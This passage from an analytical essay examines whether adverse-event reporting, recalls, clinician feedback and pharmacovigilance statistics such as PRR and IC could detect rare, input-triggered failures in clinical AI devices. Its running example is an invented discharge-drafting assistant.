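A report can describe a wrong output accurately and still leave its cause in doubt. In January 2019, a patient had a negative result from a HeartFlow analysis, which uses a CT scan to estimate blood flow in the heart's arteries. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a further scan showed that the result had been a false negative. Doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation. HeartFlow reported the event as an injury, then investigated and concluded that an analyst had made a mistake and that the software had worked properly.

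Babic and colleagues consider the injury label inaccurate because the device did not cause the harm. This standard seems too strict, since by their own summary of the regulation a reportable event can involve user error. It is also unhelpful for finding triggers. If a certain kind of scan misleads the software's users, "analyst error" could be recorded as the cause each time. Nothing in this case suggests such a pattern, but ruling it out would require details of several scans.

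An earlier analysis of 266 MAUDE reports on machine-learning devices, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, found actual harm in 16%, disruption to care in 9% and near misses in 4%. The harm figure isn't comparable to the 9% for injuries in Babic and colleagues' data, because the earlier researchers read each narrative and judged the consequences themselves, while the injury figure comes from the official category.

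Only 25 of those 266 reports were mainly about an algorithm that produced a wrong result. One mammography machine accounted for 184 of the reports, and many of the complaints about it were about parts that broke, overheated or moved unexpectedly. Seven percent of the 266 reports were about problems with how people used the devices, and 56% of those involved harm, compared with 13% of the reports about the devices themselves.

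The two kinds of problem are often hard to tell apart. In five reports, a consumer heart monitor displayed a normal rhythm while its owner was having a heart attack. The manufacturer called these use errors because the product is meant to detect irregular rhythms, not heart attacks. That is correct, but the failure still has a clear trigger, which is a heart attack with a normal rhythm in a person who takes "normal" to mean "safe".

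### When a wrong answer is not a malfunction

For some AI systems, a single case cannot show that anything went wrong. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient is healthy, the device may still be working correctly, since one in five patients with that score should be healthy. If 100 patients get that score and only 30 have the disease, the device is clearly wrong. But people report one case at a time, and none of the 70 healthy patients' cases looks like a malfunction on its own.

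A trigger can go unnoticed in the same way. A risk score might give 5% to patients with some rare feature when their real risk is 40%. When one of them falls ill, the doctor has no reason to blame the score, because a 5% risk means that about one such patient in 20 will. Among ten such patients, about four would fall ill. If the real risk were 5%, the chance of four or more would be about 1 in 1,000. Ten patients would therefore be plenty of evidence that the score is wrong, but to group them an analyst must first guess which feature they share.

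The discharge assistant's failures are easier to catch in this respect, because a pharmacist can see that a drug order is dangerous without waiting for the patient's outcome.

### Recalls

Manufacturers also recall AI devices, though not every recall follows a report. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, of which manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%). The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, long enough for the discharge assistant to produce about 100 triggered failures.

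A study of 43 recalled devices searched MAUDE and the safety notices that regulators publish in 18 European countries, and found no report or notice for 22 of the devices. The search used manufacturer and device names, so it may have missed records under other names. Some recalls of the other 21 devices may not have followed a public warning, because the study counted any report or notice up to August 2024, including those that came after the recall. Some of the European notices may only have announced the recall.

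Manufacturers had recalled 22 of the 826 devices with no report or notice, so the absence of reports should give outsiders little reassurance. The recalls are partly good news, because companies presumably found some of the faults in their own testing or through complaints that never became public reports. A company that holds logs of its product's inputs and outputs is in a much better position to find a trigger than anyone reading MAUDE.

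Ren and colleagues also recorded the types of problem in the reports and notices. Among recalled devices, the most common problems involved how people used the device (12 devices), its software (11) and its output (10). These categories don't specify the cases in which a device fails. Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 combined software with physical equipment, so some recalls may have been unrelated to the AI.

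Vague reports may still serve as warnings. Manufacturers had recalled 9 of the 18 devices with a report or notice coded "insufficient information", compared with 34 of the other 885. After adjustment for other differences, the estimated recall rate was about three times as high for devices with that code, although the plausible range ran from slightly lower than for other devices to almost thirteen times as high. An investigator might reasonably start with those devices, but would have to find the fault without help from the reports.

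### Finding the reports in the first place

Comparing reports on clinical AI requires finding them first, and most databases don't mark which devices use AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how Ong, Kale and colleagues identified AI devices for their own reviews, which covered the US, the European Union and Australia. They started with products they already knew, looked up those products' categories, and screened everything else in the same categories. They tried to automate this with language-processing software, but it wasn't accurate enough.

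The FDA keeps a separate list of AI devices. Ong and colleagues checked the supporting documents for some of them and came to doubt whether all the devices belonged on the list. This uncertainty probably explains part of the difference between the two sets of MAUDE reports described above, in which a microbe identifier dominates one and a mammography machine the other. The conclusions depend heavily on which products the researchers count as AI.

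Combining reports from different countries would help detect rare failures, since two hospitals on different continents might each see one case. Ong and colleagues' review of 20 regulatory databases worldwide, as they stood in May 2025, suggests that this would be difficult. China's adverse-event system is closed to the public, and Singapore's is open only to manufacturers and health professionals. The European Union had not yet launched the part of its new shared database that will hold safety reports, so each member country kept its own. A product may also have different names in different countries, so someone who found one case in Australia and another in Germany might not realise that the same model was responsible for both.

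### Could a reader recover the trigger?

A few reports do contain the kind of detail that can expose a trigger. One of the 266 reports concerns a cardiac ultrasound system that failed to show a leaking heart valve in a patient who later died. According to the narrative, the user had set up their own imaging presets instead of using the manufacturer's. An engineer could load those presets, scan a patient with a known leak and see whether the fault recurs. The report includes the presets because somebody had already investigated the case and thought they were worth mentioning.

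Most records offer much less:

| Needed to recreate a case | In the running example | What the records usually offer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The patient's drugs, diagnoses and notes | At best, a description in the narrative |
| Software version | The version that wrote the draft | Incomplete links between events and versions |
| Settings | The hospital's configuration | An occasional mention in the narrative |
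| Output | The dangerous order itself | A broad code, sometimes with a description |

The software version should be the easiest of these to supply because a computer can record it automatically. Yet Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that events are incompletely linked to software updates, and Ong and colleagues describe the same weakness in regulators' databases.

Summary reports lose even more detail, because a manufacturer groups several events instead of describing each one. The FDA said it ended its main summary reporting programme in 2019. But *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study of devices of all kinds, which found that the agency had continued the practice through undisclosed exemptions. In 57% of the summary reports, the manufacturer identified no problem with the device or its use, and in 38% it gave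 the device problem as "insufficient information". In addition, 11% of the reports were wrongly recorded as covering a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

This problem may also affect AI devices. Ren and colleagues classed 552 of their 903 devices as eligible for grouped summary reports of certain malfunctions, though this may not be the same arrangement as the unpublished exemptions. Grouping works well for a known fault, such as a battery that runs down early, because the cases are much alike. To find an unknown trigger, an analyst needs to see how the failures differ from ordinary cases, and a summary removes that information.

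More informative reports could make up for much of this. Suppose hospitals reported all of the assistant's roughly 5,080 errors in a year, and each report listed the patient's drugs. The dangerous drug pair would appear in at least 80 of those reports. If the pair were unrelated to the errors, it would appear in about 0.5 reports on average. Without the drug lists, the same reports would show only that the assistant sometimes drafts bad orders, which is already known.

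### ECRI's reporting network

In August 2026, ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, extended its Problem Reporting Network to cover AI. The network has taken confidential reports about medical technology since 1972, and it now has a specific route for suspected AI errors, including those caught before they reached a patient. The pharmacist who strikes out a dangerous draft could report it without first deciding whether it was legally a malfunction or the assistant legally a device.

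ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each submission and share their findings with the person who sent it. That direct contact is probably the network's main advantage for finding triggers, because an investigator could ask for the drug list and software version while the hospital still has them. When ECRI finds a hazard, it alerts manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

The scheme is voluntary, however, and because submissions are confidential, outside researchers can't search them for a case that resembles their own. They depend on ECRI's staff to notice the match. If one hospital reports to ECRI and another only to the manufacturer, the two cases may never be linked.

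ECRI announced the new route with survey results rather than cases from the network. Of 124 respondents, mostly people who manage quality, safety or risk, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, and another 35% were unsure whether they had encountered one. Nine per cent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These figures can't give an error rate, because nobody counted how many outputs the respondents had seen, and people who had noticed problems may have been more willing to answer.

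## How many triggered failures would ever be reported?

An adverse-event report about a triggered failure needs a chain of events. The harmful output has to get past the clinician who checks it. The patient then has to suffer harm that somebody recognises, somebody has to connect the harm with the software, and somebody has to file a report. Each step can happen only if the one before it did, so the sensitivity for a single failure is a product of conditional probabilities:

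P(report) = P(gets past clinician) × P(recognisable harm, if it gets past) × P(attribution, if harm) × P(report, if attribution)

Suppose that doctors and pharmacists miss half of the discharge assistant's harmful drafts, and that a quarter of the missed drafts cause recognisable harm. Suppose also that someone attributes a fifth of those harms to the software, and that a tenth of the attributed harms lead to a report. These numbers, like the others in the example, are invented.

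0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0025

So 1 triggered failure in 400 leads to a report. Of 80 in a year, 40 get past the clinician, 10 cause recognisable harm, someone attributes 2 to the software, and 0.2 lead to a report, or one report every five years on average. The chance of no reports in five years is 37% (e^(−1), by the Poisson formula).

That one report would also be easy to overlook among reports of ordinary errors. If the assistant's 5,000 background errors are just as likely to be reported, they would produce 12.5 reports a year, or about 62 in five years.

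### Which step loses the most reports?

Doubling any of the four probabilities doubles the number of reports, but some have much more room to rise than others. The table shows how the number of reports would change if one step always occurred and the other three probabilities stayed the same.

| Step | Probability in the example | Reports a year if it always occurred |
|---|---|---|
| The draft gets past the clinician | 50% | 0.4 |
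| The patient suffers recognisable harm | 25% | 0.8 |
| Someone attributes the harm to the software | 20% | 1 |
| Someone files a report | 10% | 2 |

Filing has the most room for improvement. Increasing the numbers in the top two rows would also produce more reports, but only by exposing or injuring more patients. Conversely, if clinicians caught 90% of the harmful drafts instead of half, only 8 a year would get through, and the regulator would receive one report in 25 years. An absence of reports could therefore mean that hospitals check drafts carefully or that they fail to recognise the harm.

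The probabilities of attribution and filing can both rise without anyone getting hurt. If each rose to 50%, the assistant's triggered failures would produce 2.5 reports a year.

### Do clinicians notice wrong advice?

The Kenyan clinics described earlier provide evidence from real patients. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) judged that clinicians fully adopted 25 of the 115 harmful recommendations, partly adopted 42 and did not act on 48. Clinicians therefore adopted 58% at least in part, close to the 50% in the running example. These clinicians had asked for the advice and could ignore it, whereas the discharge assistant writes the order itself, so clinicians may be more likely to let its mistakes through.

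Experiments suggest that clinicians often accept wrong advice even when they have good reason to doubt it. In Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 59 nurses and 9 physicians judged recommendations about fictional patients. More than half of the recommendations were deliberately wrong, and participants learned after each case whether the AI had been right. They still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%), although they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. The participants were mostly nurses judging diagnoses, with no patient at risk, so the exact figure may not apply to a pharmacist checking a drug order.

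The review *Augmentation or erosion* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

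Physicians seem much more likely to accept wrong advice when it looks well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them change their own. In 48 cases the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, and physicians kept their answer in 31 of them. They gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the wrong one, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so part of this gap may reflect that some wrong answers were more plausible than others. This matters little for surveillance, because physicians miss plausible errors either way.

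The physicians also had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. A busy doctor who opens a finished draft has no answer of their own yet, and may be more likely to accept the draft. Overall, the AI raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. A hospital that saw this improvement would have good reason to keep the tool and little reason to look for the cases it made worse.

Biased AI is closer to a triggered failure because its errors follow a pattern. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's reasoning did not significantly reduce this loss.

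Pathologists seem to resist bad advice much better. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the researchers classed 12 of these (10%) as harm from adopting the model's error. That count probably leaves out cases the pathologist would have got wrong anyway. Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found automation bias, meaning errors people make because they follow a machine, in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent but seemed to make them more severe.

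One reason for the difference may be that a pathologist can check the answer directly against the slide. A pharmacist who knows that two drugs are dangerous together can do the same with a discharge draft. A missing drug is harder to spot. The review *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but warns that omissions are difficult to notice because the reader has to realise that something is missing.

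The share of the assistant's harmful drafts that would get past clinicians is uncertain, but the total stays well below one report a year whether that share is low or high. If 10% got past, there would be 0.04 reports a year, and if 80% did, there would be 0.32.

### Silent corrections

The 40 harmful drafts that clinicians catch each year are the best evidence of the trigger. The clinician who catches one knows that the software wrote it and has the patient's drug list on the screen, so attributing the failure takes almost no effort. But a corrected draft harms nobody, so none of these 40 failures enters the reporting chain.

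People who use AI to write notes often correct them. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 44% of the 141 who used such tools found errors in 10–30% of the documentation, and 41% corrected nearly all of it. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant. Most of the errors may well be, but a doctor who fixes something in nearly every note is unlikely to think one more correction is worth reporting.

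Some of the corrections are medically important. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* found that clinicians frequently changed drug doses, names and details of tests. They also moved paragraphs and turned long passages into lists, so an edit alone doesn't prove the AI made a mistake.

Hospital software can record what clinicians do with a draft even if they tell no one. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs from a New York health system to show that 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the AI's draft replies to patients. A discarded draft is even weaker evidence of an error than an edited one, because the system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered.

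If clinicians reported 5% of the harmful drafts they caught, they would file 2 reports a year about the assistant, the same number as if they reported every harm they attributed to the software.

### Harm that looks like disease

A draft that gets past the clinician may not cause any visible harm. In Kenya, follow-up reviews found no adverse patient outcomes from the harmful recommendations. By the rule of three, no adverse outcomes among 67 adopted recommendations means the true rate of harm could be as high as 4.5%, but is probably not much higher. The running example assumes 25%. The assistant's harmful drafts might be more dangerous than the recommendations in Kenya, because Agweyu and colleagues rated 78 of those 115 as only minor safety concerns. If the assistant's rate were also 4.5%, there would be one report in about 28 years.

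Serious harm can also look natural. Suppose the trigger made the assistant leave out a blood thinner, and that this raised a patient's risk of a stroke in the next year from 2% to 6% (again, invented numbers). Among the 40 patients whose drafts got through, there would be about 2.4 strokes instead of 0.8. These patients needed the drug because they were already at risk, so a stroke would surprise nobody. Even a doctor who discovered the omission could say only that it was probably to blame, since a third of the strokes would have happened anyway. Harm from a missed diagnosis can look natural too, because the patient gets worse in the way the disease makes people worse.

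Hospitals often overlook harm for this reason. For its 2025 report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) identified cases of harm to hospital patients, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded them. The hospitals had missed 49% of 266 events, and the investigators couldn't establish what had happened with another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

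Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because they saw them as known complications or side effects. They could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*. Only 4% were missed because they happened after discharge, but the study began with hospital patients. The assistant's harms would nearly all occur after discharge, when the patient is at home and may go to a different hospital.

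These events didn't have to involve AI, so the figures don't measure how often people attribute harm to software. There is little direct evidence on attribution, so the 20% is the least certain number in the running example. It may be too high, because by the time a patient comes back, the discharge order has a doctor's name on it, and the next clinician may have no way to tell that an AI drafted it.

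### How much harm leads to a report?

Drug safety has the best measurements of under-reporting, because researchers have often compared voluntary reports with more thorough searches. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions that researchers found had never reached the reporting system, and the middle half of studies ranged from 82% to 98%. For serious reactions, median under-reporting was somewhat lower in general practice, at 80%, but not in hospitals, where it was 95%.

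The remaining 6% covers attribution and filing together, because researchers found these reactions by searching for them, and the patient's own doctor may never have suspected the drug. So the 6% is not the chain's probability of filing alone. The matching figure in the running example is 2% (0.2 × 0.1).

Other comparisons give similar results:

- Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, took 498 adverse events from the records of 14 Dutch hospitals and looked for them in staff reports, complaints and legal claims. They found 18 (3.6%), of which staff had reported 10 (2.0%).
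- *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review in which voluntary reports found about 4% as many events as a search of records for warning signs, such as an abnormal lab value.
- In *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients*, the same kind of search found adverse drug events at a rate of 28.75%, against 0.77% in the hospital's voluntary reports.

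The Dutch researchers may have missed a few matches because they excluded about 12% of the reports, some for being anonymous or not concerning a specific patient. Many of these reports also stayed inside the hospital, where no regulator would see them.

US hospitals captured 94 of the 266 harm events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they reported 12 of those 94 to an outside body, which is 4.5% of all 266.

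With a combined probability of 6% instead of 2%, the running example would produce 0.6 reports a year, or one every 20 months. For AI, 2% seems more realistic, because a doctor who sees a rash will think of the patient's drugs, but few would think to ask which software drafted the prescription.

Severe events aren't reliably more likely to be reported. Hospitals in the US study were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones. The Dutch study found no significant difference, though it had too few reported events to rule one out. The problem has persisted since these older studies. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) still calls under-reporting a major limitation and notes earlier evidence that it is strongly related to what professionals know and believe about reporting.

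### What could raise the number of reports?

Sparse reports can still be useful. *Study calls for proactive surveillance of device AEs* (Schneider, 2020) describes an analysis of 93 safety communications about devices that the FDA published between 2011 and 2019. Direct reports from patients, health professionals or manufacturers prompted 44 of them, more than any other source. The median time from a device's authorisation to the warning was ten years, although some of the faults may have developed late. Over ten years, the assistant would have 800 triggered failures, which would lead to an average of two reports.

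Making reports mandatory would probably help, but many events would still go unreported. Of the 94 events that US hospitals had captured, federal or state rules required them to report 15, and they reported 5 (33%). They voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79 (9%). These numbers are small, though, and events that must be reported differ from the rest. In the running example, a 33% reporting rate would produce one report every 18 months. A duty to report can't help with harms that nobody attributes to the software.

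Near-miss reports have more potential because they draw on the drafts that clinicians catch. The simplest way to collect them is a feedback button inside the software, so clinicians don't have to open another system and fill in a form. But few people press it: in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026), only 1.6% of users of a language model built into a hospital's health records gave explicit feedback. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) found that 415 of 470 physicians gave no feedback, while one user sent 151 comments.

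Asking for feedback after each task works much better. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), the 11 users of a system for analysing genetic data submitted feedback 96 times in 111 conversations. The researchers consider this 86% rate a conservative estimate because one task could take several conversations. The table applies these rates to the 40 triggered failures that clinicians catch in the running example.

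| How the software collects feedback | Participation | Triggered failures flagged a year |
|---|---|---|
| Optional feedback in health records | 1.6% of users | 0.6 |
| Optional feedback on an AI scribe | 12% of physicians | 4.7 |
| Request after each task | 86% of conversations | 35 |

The top two rows use generous reporting rates, because someone who gives feedback once may not flag every error. Even so, the optional feedback in the first row would produce three times as many warnings as the full chain of harm, attribution and filing. Clinicians would also flag about 62 ordinary errors for each triggered failure, so someone would still have to find the pattern.

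Feedback has led to repairs. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a team that sorted 107 comments into themes and changed the software in response. Error reports fell from 78.6% of the comments in September to 30% in December. That share could have fallen because the software improved or because users got tired of reporting errors. The most common complaint, that the agent failed to produce structured actions for the patient's chart, appeared in 42 comments. A fault that common is much easier to find than one that occurs in 1 draft in 10,000.

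A few enthusiastic users can skew the reports. In the scribe study, one sleep specialist's comments formed a whole category of problems. This skew might help detect a triggered failure. If the failures were concentrated in ten transplant centres, one pharmacist who flagged every bad draft could reveal the problem.

A hospital could also require a rating for every draft. Users are willing to give negative ratings. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, where the vendor required structured feedback, physicians marked 75 of 208 AI summaries as negative. If each rating took five seconds, rating the assistant's 5,000 drafts would take each hospital about seven hours a year. The larger risk is that people stop reading the drafts before rating them. With 199 of every 200 drafts acceptable, a pharmacist could approve them all by habit and almost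 always be right.

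## Can signal-detection statistics find the pattern in reports?

Drug regulators receive too many adverse-event reports to study each one, so they use statistics to choose which to read first. The standard method, disproportionality analysis, tests whether a product and an event appear together in reports more often than expected. It compares reports only with other reports, so it doesn't require knowing how many people used the product. It can also connect cases from hospitals that have had no contact with each other.

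### The two-by-two table

An analyst sorts every report in a database by whether it names the product and whether it names the event. Here is an invented database of 100,000 reports:

| | Names the event | Names other events only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | a = 3 | b = 197 | 200 |
| All other products | c = 300 | d = 99,500 | 99,800 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the product's reports by its share of all other reports:

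PRR = [a/(a + b)] ÷ [c/(c + d)] = (3/200) ÷ (300/99,800) ≈ 5.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a/b) ÷ (c/d) = (3/197) ÷ (300/99,500) ≈ 5.1

The two are close because the event is rare in both rows. Neither measures risk. A PRR of 5 means that the event makes up five times the usual share of the product's reports. This could happen because the product causes the event or because people report few other problems with it.

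The information component (IC) compares the observed number of reports, O, with the number expected if the product and the event were unrelated, E. The product accounts for 200 of the 100,000 reports and the event for 303, so E = 200 × 303/100,000 = 0.606. R Documentation's *Information component*, the manual page for a statistics package, gives the formula:

IC = log₂[(O + 0.5)/(E + 0.5)] = log₂(3.5/1.106) ≈ 1.66

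An IC of 0 means that there are as many reports as expected, and each extra point doubles the ratio inside the brackets.

The added halves are a form of Bayesian shrinkage. They act as a weak prior belief that the product and the event are unrelated, which real reports gradually outweigh. Ratios based on very low expected counts vary widely by chance, and *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery* recommends shrinkage to protect against this. If an analyst expects 0.01 reports and one arrives, the raw ratio is 100 and the shrunken ratio is 2.9. In the table above, shrinkage cuts the ratio from 5.0 to 3.2. With 100 times as many reports in every cell, it would barely change the ratio.

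### Three reports, two verdicts

Analysts commonly call a result a signal if the PRR is at least 2, the chi-squared statistic is at least 4 and there are three or more reports. *Cardiovascular Safety Landscape of ADT in Prostate Cancer Treatment* is one study that uses this rule, while noting that no standard has universal acceptance. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from one in which the product and the event are unrelated:

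χ² = N(ad − bc)² ÷ [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] ≈ 9.5

Here N is the total number of reports. The usual correction for small counts lowers the result to about 5.9, which still passes. The ROR also passes, because its 95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 15.9, is above 1.

The IC does not flag the pattern, because its usual test requires the lower end of its 95% interval to be above 0, and here it is below 0. The interval comes from a gamma distribution with shape O + 0.5 = 3.5 and rate E + 0.5 = 1.106. The 2.5% point of that distribution is 0.764, so the lower end of the interval is log₂(0.764) ≈ −0.39.

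The disagreement arises mainly because chi-squared relies on an approximation that works badly when the expected count is below one. A value of 9.5 normally corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 500. But if 0.606 reports are expected, the Poisson chance of three or more is 2.4%, or about 1 in 40. Screening 1,000 unrelated product-event pairs with similar expected counts would turn up about 24 with three or more reports. Shrinkage also makes the IC somewhat more conservative.

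A fourth report would lift the IC's lower bound to about 0.28, enough for a signal. Two reports can never be enough, however low the expected count, and three are enough only if the expected count is below about 0.34. (R Documentation says the count has to exceed three, but its own formula allows three.)

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) says that the choice of threshold affects performance far more than the choice of statistic. To limit false alarms, it favors requiring more reports over requiring a higher ratio. That makes sense for a popular drug with hundreds of reports a month, but if a failure produces one report every five years, each extra report required delays detection by about five years.

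### When the same problem has three codes

Suppose the three reports in the table describe the same kind of failure, but one reporter codes it as an incorrect result, another codes it as a software problem, and the third can't find a suitable term. If the other products' 300 reports split equally the same three ways, the analyst has three tables, each with 1 report among 200 for the product and 100 among 99,800 for all other products.

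| | One shared code | Each of three codes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports for the product | 3 | 1 |
| PRR | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Chi-squared, uncorrected | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Lower bound of the IC | −0.39 | −2.7 |
| Signal under the common PRR rule? | Yes | No |

The PRR is unchanged, but every table now fails the common rule. A single report is weak evidence anyway, because chance alone would produce at least one under a given code 18% of the time.

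Splitting reports of related events across several terms can hide a signal for drugs too. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) works through examples from VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of almost 40 million reports. Tisagenlecleucel, a cancer treatment that weakens the immune system, had three reports of "respiratory tract infection" where two were expected. Adding related terms such as pneumonia and sinusitis raised the count to 109 reports against 83 expected, and a signal appeared.

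Broader categories can also hide a signal. The psoriasis drug efalizumab had 23 reports in a broad group of nerve disorders, not clearly more than the 16 expected. It had ten reports under the narrow term for one kind of nerve damage, where two were expected. An analyst who doesn't know what the failure looks like can't know how broad a category to use, and trying many produces more false alarms.

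### The discharge assistant's reports

The assistant's triggered failures lead to 0.2 reports a year, because most harmful drafts don't make it through every step from failure to report. Over five years the average is one report, and the chance of at least three is 1 − e^(−1)(1 + 1 + ½), or about 8%. Even the lenient PRR rule, which requires three reports, would therefore miss the problem about 92% of the time.

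That calculation optimistically assumes that the three reports would stand out. The assistant's ordinary errors produce about 62 reports in the same five years, and nearly all of them also concern bad medication orders. Disproportionality analysis would find a strong link between the assistant and bad medication orders because other devices, such as pacemakers and hip implants, don't write medication orders. It would find the same link if the trigger didn't exist. The triggered failures raise the expected count from about 62 to about 63, but the count typically varies by about 8 by chance.

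More reporting would solve only the first of these problems. If clinicians reported every harm they attributed to the software, there would be an average of two reports a year and a 99.7% chance of at least three within five years. But they would presumably also report more ordinary errors, and an analyst would still need a way to tell the triggered failures from those errors.

The European Medicines Agency also suggests watching for sudden increases in reports about a product, which could reveal a manufacturing fault or a change in how people use it. In principle this suits software, because an update can suddenly create a trigger. But such an update would raise the assistant's total only from 12.5 reports a year to 12.7.

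### How well do these methods find known side effects?

Researchers test signal detection on reference sets, which mix drug-event pairs they believe are real side effects with pairs they believe are unrelated. They often summarise the results as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen real side effect scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

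Signal-detection statistics have performed modestly in tests. In *An MCEM Framework for Drug Safety Signal Detection and Combination*, a standard Bayesian method had an average AUC of 0.68 on FDA drug reports. It did best on kidney failure, at 0.69, and worst on heart attacks, at 0.58, possibly in part because heart attacks are common without any drug. *Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm* tested the IC on two reference sets and found AUCs of 0.67 and 0.62.

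*A Method to Combine Signals from Spontaneous Reporting Systems* (2015) had better results, with an AUC of 0.76 for reports alone and 0.82 for reports combined with health records. These figures come from different drugs and events, so they can't be ranked.

In a test on European reports from 2003 to 2007, signal-detection statistics would have flagged 53.6% of adverse reactions earlier than the methods in use at the time (Macdonald, 2010, *EVPM speeds adverse event detection in some cases, study*). The existing methods were faster for about 20%. A regulator would do better with both than with either alone.

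All these tests favour the statistics because the side effects on their reference lists are already established, often with the help of many reports. An unknown trigger with one report in five years is much harder to find, and no AUC from a drug study estimates the chance of finding it.

### Applying the statistics to devices

Comparing device reports can reveal large differences between products. In *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, Segar, Lambeth and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,930 MAUDE reports on four catheter systems that treat an irregular heartbeat with electrical pulses. For one system, Varipulse, 162 of 403 reports (40.2%) mentioned a stroke or a related event. For the other three, the share ranged from 5.3% to 9.5%. Together, those three had 438 such reports out of 6,512, which gives Varipulse a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of about 6.

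Segar and colleagues didn't calculate this ratio or test the difference, because the systems had been on sale for different lengths of time and their manufacturers may report differently. They also had no count of procedures. A complication's share of reports can differ greatly from its rate per procedure. For another system, Farapulse, 15.6% of reports involved bleeding or fluid around the heart, but a registry of 17,642 patients found the bleeding complication in 0.36% of procedures.

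Even so, a PRR of 6 based on 162 reports is a good reason to investigate. The comparison works because the four products do the same job and a stroke has a recognisable name. The researchers searched the reports' narratives for keywords chosen in advance, and 39.6% of the reports matched none of their categories. The same technique could find a trigger only if someone already knew which word to look for.

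Clinical AI has no comparison group as good as this. Most of the 943 AI device reports that Babic and colleagues collected concern a microbe identifier and a glucose monitor, and the main complaint about both is wrong results. A new AI product with an unusually high share of reports about wrong results could look normal beside them.

Drug researchers call this masking. Statins, which lower cholesterol, account for 43% of VigiBase's reports of rhabdomyolysis, or muscle breakdown. Fusaroli and colleagues found that the statin reports hid a possible link between rhabdomyolysis and the antidepressant venlafaxine until 2010. With those reports removed, the link was visible in 2003. An analyst could remove reports about the microbe identifier and the glucose monitor in the same way, but only 349 reports from 14 years would remain, and two types of product account for more than half of those.

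### A trigger is an interaction

A two-by-two table classifies reports only by product and event. A triggered failure also depends on context, such as a pair of drugs or a scanner setting, so averaging over all contexts can hide it.

Ceftriaxone, an antibiotic, is a close parallel. VigiBase has 297 reports that link it with hepatitis, fewer than the 350 expected. But 58 of those reports are for patients aged 75 to 86, against 34 expected, and 31 are for patients over 85, against 13 expected. The effect seems to be concentrated in older people, and hepatitis is now on the drug's label. Analysts could find this pattern because reports usually give the patient's age, and age is an obvious way to divide the reports.

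The European Medicines Agency recommends this kind of subgroup analysis for large international databases but warns that it may not help in small ones. Grouping by age and by region gave the most promising results, but neither would isolate failures triggered by a phrase in a doctor's note.

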